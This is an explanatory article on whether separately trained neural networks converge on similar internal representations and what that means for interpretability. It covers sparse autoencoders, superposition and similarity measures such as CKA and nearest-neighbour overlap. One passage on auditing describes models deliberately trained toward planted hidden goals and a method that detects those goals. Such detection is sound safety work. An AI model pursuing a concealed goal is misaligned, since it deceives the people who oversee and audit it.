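# Convergent representations across AI models as evidence for the assumptions of interpretability

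## What interpretability assumes, and how convergence could support it

Separately trained neural networks often come to represent the same inputs in similar ways, even when they have different architectures or training data, and to some extent when one learned from images and the other from text. Researchers call this convergence of representations. It bears on interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal workings. Interpretability researchers mostly assume that networks store information as a long list of distinct features, each with its own place. If many networks independently learned the same features, that would be a good reason to believe this assumption. But networks may also have similar representations because they learned from much the same data, or because the methods used to compare them overstate their similarity.

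### Reading a feature from activations

When a network processes a sentence or a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one for each artificial neuron in the layer. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, and it is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Similar inputs tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. In a language model, for example, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry", and farther from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

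A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about tennis". To read a feature, researchers choose a direction in activation space and measure how far the activation vector extends along it. This only requires multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results. Researchers often find the direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples.

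A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which property it is used to detect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time.

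A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two. Researchers test for use with an intervention, changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the output changes to match.

### Directions, sparsity and superposition

Probing of this kind relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode features as directions whose contributions add up. In symbols, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is roughly

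$$\mathbf{x} \approx a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_M\mathbf{d}_M,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the input has that feature. The features themselves can be as complicated as you like. Recognising a dog in a photograph takes a great deal of non-linear computation, and the hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the values of the features to the activation vector. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a practical reason to expect linearity: most of a network's arithmetic consists of linear functions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

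In *From superposition to sparse codes*, for example, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture with both. The sum of the activation vectors for the first two pictures was close to the vector for the third. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two together. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

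It is less clear how far this generalises. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which models represent every feature they use along a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples. The language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network stores a word's position in concentric shells. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample could be a feature it doesn't cover. However, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that ordered circles like the one for the months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear, so a circle alone does not refute the strong version.

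Interpretability also assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline concerns tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a lopsided result, but almost none of the other things a text could be about, such as cats or algebraic geometry.

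Sparsity makes the third assumption workable. There are far more things to represent than a layer has neurons, and the superposition hypothesis is that models store them anyway, as directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Storing features this way causes interference, because when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions look slightly active too. As long as few features are active at once, the interference stays small and the network can filter most of it out.

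Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, in a pentagon. For realistic layers, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, with reasonable sparsity, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons while the next layer can still easily access them.

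Superposition would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a layer holds more features than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so reading the neurons one by one will not recover the features.

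### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for recovering them is the sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of mostly zeros, and the decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}.$$

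The function $\sigma$ keeps the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ from going negative and sets most of them to zero. Each column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and together the columns make up a learned dictionary. An entry of the dictionary is called a latent, because whether it corresponds to a feature of the model is exactly what nobody knows in advance. Training minimises

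$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}),$$

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction, $S$ is a penalty on using many latents (the sum of the entries of $\mathbf{f}$, for example), and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Some designs add a further term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

A made-up case shows how it works. Suppose that a layer has four neurons and the dictionary has eight latents, and that the activation vector for the Wimbledon headline is (2.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5). Three latents are active and five are at zero:

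| Latent | Direction | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| a final | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| England | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4) |
| Sum | | | (2.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) |

The squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 3.5 = 0.035, so the loss is 0.055. The rebuilt vector's component along the tennis direction is 2.6 instead of 2, because the "a final" direction points partly the same way. The encoder has to correct for this interference.

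### One correct list

Many interpretability researchers have hoped to find a set of features that is canonical as well as useful. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique (no rival set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). Canonical features would be to a model roughly what the chemical elements are to matter.

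This does not follow from the other assumptions. If we add a ninth latent to the example, "tennis final", that points along the sum of the first two contributions, two active latents rebuild the vector exactly as well as three did, and the penalty drops from 0.035 to about 0.032. Training therefore favours the compound over its parts, at least for inputs where the two go together. Leask and colleagues found the same thing in real dictionaries, where a latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Retraining is also a problem, because two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of the run, learn partly different dictionaries.

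However, Peng and colleagues have proved a theorem that makes canonicity more plausible. It assumes that a model's representations are sums of at most *K* features from a fixed dictionary, that the features' directions overlap little enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the inputs are rich enough to exercise every combination of *K* features. Under these assumptions, no other such dictionary of the same size matches the representations exactly with *K* or fewer features per input, and any smaller one has to use at least 2*K* features on some inputs. Linearity and sparsity are premises of the theorem, and Peng and colleagues say that it does not prove that atomic features exist.

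Sparsity may also fail to single out the learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the ordinary neurons in a language model's multilayer perceptron layers give as sparse a description as a sparse autoencoder does. If two quite different descriptions are equally sparse, we need another criterion to choose between them, and agreement across models is one candidate.

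### Universality, and why auditors care

That idea is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2020, Olah and colleagues built *Zoom In* around three claims that they called speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks that carry out recognisable computations. The third, universality, was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Researchers had previously suggested this under the name "convergent learning". Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen a couple of low-level features, such as curve detectors, in several families of image classifier, including AlexNet, VGG19 and residual networks.

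They thought circuits research could continue without universality but would look very different. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models, study each from scratch, and hope that those models stop changing every year.

When Elhage and colleagues tried to define "feature", they found the broadest candidate, any function of the input, too loose, partly because the features they had in mind form reliably across models. The definition they worked with requires recurrence, since it defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably devote a neuron. Researchers who use this definition can't present recurrence as a discovery, because they have already assumed it. For convergence to count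 as evidence, they have to identify the features in each model separately and only then check whether they match.

The answer matters in practice to people who audit models. Each new model currently needs a new sparse autoencoder, new labels for its latents and new checks on those labels. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this extra work a "transparency tax". To avoid it, they take one well-labelled dictionary, from Google's Gemma 2 2B, and look for a rotation that aligns it with another model's activations. When they transferred a query for chess this way, it picked out units that fire on chess writing in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence for linear features in one model need not hold for a model with different training data or a different architecture. Convergence would justify applying findings from one model to another, and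 Puri and colleagues cite it, together with the linear representation hypothesis, as the grounds for their method.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, also use what the models do not share. They train one dictionary on a panel of four models, interpret it once, and attach a new model by fitting a linear map. A second dictionary captures whatever the panel's features cannot reconstruct, and an auditor can search it for oddities. In a test, Wu and Che secretly trained two new models towards planted goals, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. In all six runs of one comparison, the top-ranked latent in the second dictionary corresponded to the planted goal. The shared dictionary did less well, leaving 59 per cent of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73 per cent in Qwen's unexplained, compared with 31 to 53 per cent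 for the models in the panels.

### The argument from convergence

Written out in full, the case for reading convergence as support for canonical features runs like this:

1. Separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways.
2. They do so because they have picked up structure in the world that any capable model would need, and not because of something incidental that they have in common.
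3. That structure consists of a great many properties, few of which hold of any one input, and networks store each property along a direction.
4. Networks that share the structure therefore share the list of properties, and they use that list in computing their outputs.

Therefore capable models all compute with the same list of sparse linear features, and a sound method applied to any of them would recover that list.

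The first two premises are close to the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in *Position* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Klindt and colleagues, who build on the assumption that there is a definite structure behind the data, acknowledge that it is somewhat controversial.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) give the fullest defence of the premise about sparse properties in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They propose that each input has a small set of attributes that depend only on the input, while each model adds its own strengths for the attributes, its own directions and some noise. Two inputs that share many attributes then end up close together in any model with low noise and little overlap between directions. In support, they report that the sparse codes they extracted from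 different models often agreed better than the original activations did. However, they derive convergence from sparse linear features. To infer sparse linear features from convergence, one would also have to show that no other kind of structure produces the same agreement.

One of two rival explanations is that the similarity is real but comes from shared causes in training. Quanta Magazine points out that models trained on the same data may agree just because they have all learned the quirks of that dataset. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and agreement between image models and language models is better still. Even then, the choice of test material can favor agreement. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist, objects that the captioned Wikipedia pictures behind the best-known result were designed to carry much the same information in picture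 and caption. Individual features may also depend on the data. Lee and colleagues report work on two language models in which a linear relation links countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives, a difference that corresponds to how often the pairs occur together in the training text. This dependence on shared data might not matter to an auditor, since features that recur because every company trains on the same web pages would still be found across models, at least until someone trains a model on different data.

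The other rival explanation is that the similarity is partly an artefact of measurement. Researchers choose which layers and inputs to compare and which formula to use, and each choice can change the result. Bangachev and colleagues cite the finding that one popular similarity score is high even for two tables of unrelated random numbers if the vectors are long enough. Matching individual features can also mislead. Olah and colleagues imagined a fur-texture detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another, which would fire on many of the same pictures without being the same feature. And if sparse autoencoders tend to merge "tennis" and "final" into one feature when the two occur together, that feature could appear in many models because of the autoencoders' sparsity penalty, regardless of how the models themselves represent the two concepts.

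### Four things that models could share

A good deal also hangs on what "similar" means in the first premise. Two models could share any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. Who is near whom. For each input, the closest other inputs are the same in both models. "Cat" has "dog" and "wolf" for neighbours in each, and only the order counts.
2. Distances. The sizes agree as well. If "cat" is three times as far from "jellyfish" as from "dog" in one model, it is about three times as far in the other.
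3. Geometry up to a rotation. A single rigid turn of the whole space, with a reflection if necessary, carries every vector in one model close to its counterpart in the other.
4. Individual features. The tennis feature in one model has a partner in the other that is active on the same inputs, and so on down the list.

If all distances matched exactly, geometry would guarantee a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto the other's. Researchers treat matching distances and such a rotation as separate claims because real models agree only partly. A score averaged over all pairs of inputs can be high when the models agree only on the coarse clusters, but a rotation has to map each vector to its counterpart.

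A good rotation is enough for much of what auditors want, since it maps any labelled direction from one model to the other. But it maps every direction equally well, meaningful or not, so it doesn't show which directions are features. The theorem of Peng and colleagues suggests that sparsity could be used to identify them, if the representations are sparse sums of features.

The items on the list also don't strictly build on one another. On Bangachev and colleagues' account, two models could assign the same attributes to every input and still differ in the distances between inputs, because each model represents the attributes with different strengths. A poor match in distances is therefore weak evidence against shared features.

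## How the similarity of two representations is measured

If a layer of one model has 1,000 neurons and a layer of another has 4,000, the same input produces two vectors of different lengths, which can't be subtracted from each other. Equal widths would not help much, because the 17th neuron of one model has no particular relation to the 17th neuron of the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that subtraction fails even if the second network is a copy of the first with its neurons listed in a different order. The copy computes the same thing, but the difference between the two sets of vectors is almost never zero.

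### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Most measures get round this by comparing relations between inputs. Researchers run the same *n* inputs through both models and write the first model's activations as a matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and the second model's as $Y$. They then take the inner product of every pair of rows of $X$, which gives the table

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad K_{ij} = \mathbf{x}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}_j.$$

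This table, called the Gram matrix, has *n* rows and *n* columns regardless of how many neurons the layer has. The entry in row 3, column 8 describes the same two inputs in every model's table, so two tables can be compared entry by entry without matching neurons.

Here is a made-up example with four headlines and a layer of two neurons. One neuron represents the feature "tennis" and the other "England". Each neuron's value is positive when its feature is present and negative when it is absent. The last four columns are the Gram matrix.

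| Headline | Tennis | England | W | F | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon (W) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| French Open (F) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| London election (L) | −2 | 1 | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Paris election (P) | −2 | −1 | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

The same table gives the distances between inputs, since the squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is $K_{ii} - 2K_{ij} + K_{jj}$. Wimbledon is 2 away from the French Open, 4 from the London election and about 4.47 from the Paris election.

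The method also works for an image model and a language model if the inputs come in pairs. Huh and colleagues make one table of inner products between pictures and another of inner products between their captions. Row *i* stands for a picture in the first table and for its caption in the second. Neuroscientists use the same method to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models, and *Representational geometry* calls it the "representational dissimilarity trick".

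The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ does not record the overall orientation of the activation vectors. If $Q$ is a rotation, then $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the matrix unchanged. A score is invariant to a change if the change never affects it, so any score computed from the Gram matrix alone is invariant to rotation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey several dozen measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They advise researchers to decide first which differences between representations do not matter to them, and then to pick a measure that is invariant to exactly those.

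### Who is near whom

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) uses the least information. For each input, researchers find the *k* closest other inputs in each model and count how many the two lists have in common:

$$\text{mKNN}_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of the *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the first model. A score of 0.3 with *k* = 10 means that, on average, three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. (A few of those will be shared by chance, which is a matter for the next section.)

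The score depends only on which items are in each neighbour list. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) note in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that any transformation that preserves the neighbour sets leaves the score unchanged. Such transformations include rotation, rescaling, and any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. An invertible linear map does not generally preserve that order, so it can change the score. A common variant divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. If two models share five neighbours out of ten, mKNN is 0.5 and the variant is 5/15, or about 0.33, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

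### Comparing the values in the tables

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the values themselves. Researchers first subtract each neuron's average over the inputs, then compute

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the results", and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The first form is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treating each table as one long vector. This is the linear version. Other versions replace the inner product with another measure of similarity.

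The second form comes from an identity used in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which proposed CKA for neural networks. Comparing the two tables input by input gives the same number as taking the inner product of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, squaring each result and adding them up. CKA therefore combines all pairs of neurons without selecting particular ones.

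CKA is invariant to rotation and to rescaling the whole space, but not to stretching some directions more than others. It is also dominated by the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained from different seeds and found that, in a layer of 64 units, they agreed in only about ten dimensions, the number of classes in the dataset. Two representations can have a high CKA even if they differ in all the directions with less variance.

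Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, starts from a table of distances. Researchers list the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances between pairs of inputs in each model and correlate the two lists, usually by rank:

$$\text{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}(\mathbf{d}_X, \mathbf{d}_Y).$$

With Euclidean distances, RSA is invariant to rotation, rescaling, and any stretching that preserves the order of the distances, but an invertible linear map can change its result. These invariances depend on the choice of distance. The original version used one minus the correlation between two activation vectors, and Klabunde and colleagues list that version as not invariant to rotation.

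### Fitting one representation to the other

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second model's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the ones already found, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{\mathbf{w},\,\mathbf{v}}\ \text{corr}(X\mathbf{w},\, Y\mathbf{v}), \qquad \text{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i,$$

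where *p* is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Since the weights are free, any invertible linear map of either representation leaves the score untouched, and rotation and rescaling are special cases. Bending the space in a non-linear way can change the score even if the order of the distances survives.

There is a reasonable argument for ignoring invertible linear maps, as CCA does, because the next layer's weights can undo such a map and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object that the measure then breaks down for wide layers. Once a layer has as many neurons as there are test inputs, an invertible linear map can carry almost any set of points exactly onto any other, and they prove that every full-rank representation of this kind gets the same score. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in the whole training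 set. They also object that CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction, which carries information. Networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, but CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only on the large components or only on the small ones.

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) partly solves this problem. It keeps only the components of each representation that together explain most of its variance, typically 99 per cent, and averages the canonical correlations between them. Rotating or rescaling a whole representation does not change the score, but other invertible linear maps can change it if they alter which components are kept. Non-linear stretching can also change the score, as it can with CCA.

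Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. This was true 99.3 per cent of the time with linear CKA, but only 10.6 and 15.1 per cent of the time with the best versions of CCA and SVCCA, which is little better than guessing. The test assumes that layers in the same position do the same job. However, all the measures did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

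Procrustes distance is stricter than CCA about the fit. It allows only a rotation, with a reflection if necessary, and measures what is left over:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q}\ \|X - YQ\|_F, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

A distance of 0 means a perfect fit. If the layers differ in width, researchers can pad the narrower one with zeros. Rotation does not change the distance, but rescaling does unless researchers first scale both representations to the same overall size. Other linear maps also change it, as does stretching that preserves only the ranking of distances between points. Williams and colleagues favour measures of this family because they obey the triangle inequality, which means that if models A and B are both close to C, then A and B cannot be far apart. CKA, RSA and CCA in their usual forms do not guarantee this, which matters when researchers sort hundreds of networks into clusters.

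### Turning the axes by 45 degrees

Now take the four headlines and rotate the whole plane by 45 degrees. Call the result a second model.

| Headline | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| French Open | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| London election | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| Paris election | −0.71 | −2.12 |

Neuron 1 is now proportional to tennis minus England, and neuron 2 to tennis plus England, so neither can be labelled with one feature. Neuron 1 responds three times as strongly to the French Open headline as to the Wimbledon headline, although both are equally about tennis.

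The next table compares the original model with this one and, for contrast, with three models made by stretching the original. The last row gives the average correlation between neurons after the best one-to-one matching.

| Measure | Rotated by 45° | Everything doubled | Tennis axis doubled | England axis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mKNN, *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
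| RSA, Euclidean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CCA and SVCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | 0 | 4.47 | 4 | 4 |
| One-to-one correlation | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every measure defined so far gives the rotated model a perfect score. The Gram matrix is identical, so the neighbours and distances are too, and computing the Procrustes distance reverses the rotation. The original version of RSA, however, falls to −0.5, because correlating two activation vectors involves subtracting each vector's own average over the neurons, and a rotation changes that average. With only two neurons, the effect is extreme. The drop is a side effect of the formula and doesn't show whether the neurons carry the same features.

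The rotated model still has all the same information. Tennis still has a direction, halfway between the two axes, and a linear probe would find it. But the score would be the same whether the model computed with tennis and England, with their sum and difference, or with no preferred directions at all. Even a high score on these measures therefore cannot by itself show that two models share individual features.

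Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, randomly rotated the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, many of which are recognisable edge detectors. Hardly any trace of edge detectors remained in the individual filters, but the original and rotated versions are equivalent under CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance.

### Measures that depend on the axes

Whether invariance to rotation is a defect depends on whether the axes mean anything. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) states that if the choice of axes is arbitrary, a single neuron carries no significant information and there is little point in interpreting it. Kornblith and colleagues had defended invariance to rotation partly by arguing that, with suitably symmetric starting weights, fixed rotations of the activations do not affect how training tends to go. Khosla and Williams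 reply that networks apply their non-linear functions to each neuron separately. A common one sets negative values to zero. Such a function treats the neurons' own axes differently from all other directions, which could push training towards particular axes.

To find out, researchers need a measure that a rotation can change. The simplest is one-to-one matching, which has the same formula as Procrustes distance except that it allows only a reordering of the neurons:

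$$d_{\text{match}}(X,Y) = \min_{P}\ \|X - YP\|_F, \qquad P \text{ a permutation}.$$

This distance is 3.42 for the rotated headlines, while their Procrustes distance is 0. Researchers can also choose the pairing with the highest average correlation, as in the last row of the table. In that pairing, the tennis neuron has a correlation of 0.89 with its partner, and the England neuron has a correlation of only 0.45. Stretching any one axis doesn't change the average correlation, because correlation ignores the scale of each neuron's responses.

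Neurons can't all be matched one-to-one when two layers have different widths. One alternative is to match each neuron in the first model with its best partner in the second and let partners be reused. Khosla and Williams show the problem with this using two uncorrelated networks of three neurons each and a third network that contains all six neurons. Each small network matches the large one perfectly. Under this measure, a wide enough layer looks similar to any other layer. Their own method, soft matching, splits each neuron's weight among several partners and uses all the neurons in each layer equally. It gives the large network a score of 0.5 with each small one.

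Researchers used soft matching to test whether the axes of trained image classifiers are arbitrary. They rotated one network's activations a little at a time and recomputed the score. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no systematic difference. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, for networks that differed in seed, architecture or training dataset. The neurons of these networks therefore match more closely than expected by chance, though far from perfectly.

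If features are stored in superposition, neurons are the wrong things to match. Researchers can instead apply the same formulas to sparse autoencoders, with one column for each latent's activations. The warning about wide layers then matters more, since dictionaries are usually much wider than the layers they describe. The result also depends on which dictionary the autoencoder learned. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) builds an RSA-like table from sparse, non-negative components. The table records roughly whether two images activate the same components. In simulations, even small rotations of the axes changed these components.

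### Low scores for identical features

Measures that ignore rotation can also give a low score to two models that carry the same features. In the table of scores, tripling the England axis reduced CKA to 0.62, although both models carried the same two features on the same two neurons. A model with nine identical England neurons would have the same Gram matrix as the stretched model, and so the same score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features among the things that can lower CKA between models that match exactly under a looser definition.

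Superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons, makes this worse. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers two models that store the same list of feature values $\mathbf{z}$, each with its own matrix of feature directions, so that the activations are $A\mathbf{z}$ in one and $B\mathbf{z}$ in the other. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then for many inputs CKA comes close to the cosine of the angle between the matrices $G_A = A^\top A$ and $G_B = B^\top B$. These matrices record how much each pair of feature directions overlaps, so the score depends on how each model packs its features. If the packings are random and independent, and there are far fewer neurons than features, the score is roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features. Two models that pack the same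 1,000 features into 100 neurons in this way would score about 0.1. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that some pairs of models with only some features in common scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features packed them more tightly. The effect would be smaller if real models do not pack their features independently, which is possible. Liu and colleagues also suggest that nearest neighbours are preserved better than distances under this kind of compression, but they have not worked this out formally.

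To address this, they compare sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations. For most pairs of layers in the image models DINO and CLIP, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. Some of the improvement may therefore come from that training, so it is weaker evidence of shared features than a match between separately learned dictionaries would be.

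## The 2024 evidence for convergence, and the correction for chance

The current debate about convergence started with two experiments in the 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues that proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. Both experiments measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 10 and found that more capable models agree more. Researchers have since argued about how much agreement to expect from models that have nothing in common, and whether agreement still rises with capability after subtracting that amount.

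### Vision models that solve more tasks

The first experiment compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of many sizes, trained on tasks such as classifying photographs, filling in hidden patches or matching pictures to captions. Sixty were convolutional networks trained contrastively, which means they learned to represent two versions of the same picture similarly. The last was an untrained convolutional network with random weights.

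Huh and colleagues measured competence by training linear probes on each model's representations for the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78 models. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average overlap within each group on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of scenes.

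Models in the stronger groups overlapped more with each other, while the weak ones varied widely. Huh and colleagues described this pattern by adapting the first line of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families.

The pattern is real, but the groups probably differ in more than competence. Fifty-six of the sixty convolutional networks were trained on special research datasets, many of them made of synthetic images. A network trained only on synthetic images is likely to do badly on the benchmark, and its unusual training data is also likely to make it differ from the other models. So the experiment can't show whether competence itself makes models alike.

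### Pictures and captions

The second experiment compared models that had never seen the same kind of input. Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision transformers, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, the overlap is the share of its ten nearest pictures whose captions are also among the ten nearest to its own caption.

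Several choices in the set-up turned out to matter later:

- For the vision models, they used the vector at the class token, a special position that gathers information about the whole picture. For the language models, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in the caption. Using only the last token gave no strong signal.
- Transformers produce a few extremely large activation values, so they clipped everything above the 95th percentile. They then scaled each vector to length 1.
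- They did not know in advance which layers would match. They therefore compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured a language model's skill by how well it predicted 4 million tokens of web text. More skilled language models had representations that overlapped more with those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models better. Language models that were closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also scored higher on a test of common sense and one of school mathematics.

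CLIP models overlapped with the language models more than other vision models did. This is expected, because CLIP learns from images and captions together, which also makes it weaker evidence that models trained separately develop similar representations. The overlap was lower for CLIP models that had been further trained on image classification alone.

The absolute scores were low. The highest was 0.16, which means that a picture shared, on average, 1.6 of its ten neighbours with its caption. Huh and colleagues noted this and left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

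They also noted that some information exists in only one medium. No caption conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't converge on information that only one of them receives. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarise long picture descriptions to various lengths, and the longer summaries aligned better with the pictures. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, and did not expect it from systems built for one narrow purpose. They attributed the rise in alignment to fewer representations working for larger, more broadly trained models, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

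"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports in an appendix that centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure tried first, showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper argues that CKA was too strict for its purpose, because it counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. To check this, it tests a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. This version is the same as ordinary CKA when all 1,024 inputs count as neighbours, and the trend became clearer as the neighbourhood shrank. This was already a sign in 2024 that the growing agreement was mostly about close neighbours.

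### Why wide layers look similar by chance

Gröger and colleagues start from the point that nobody can interpret a similarity score without knowing what two unrelated models would get. For mutual nearest-neighbour overlap this is easy to work out. With 1,024 inputs, each input has 1,023 possible neighbours. If the second model's ten neighbours have nothing to do with the first model's, each of them has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the first list. The expected score is therefore

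$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.01,$$

however wide the layers are. The best score of 0.16 was about 16 times that.

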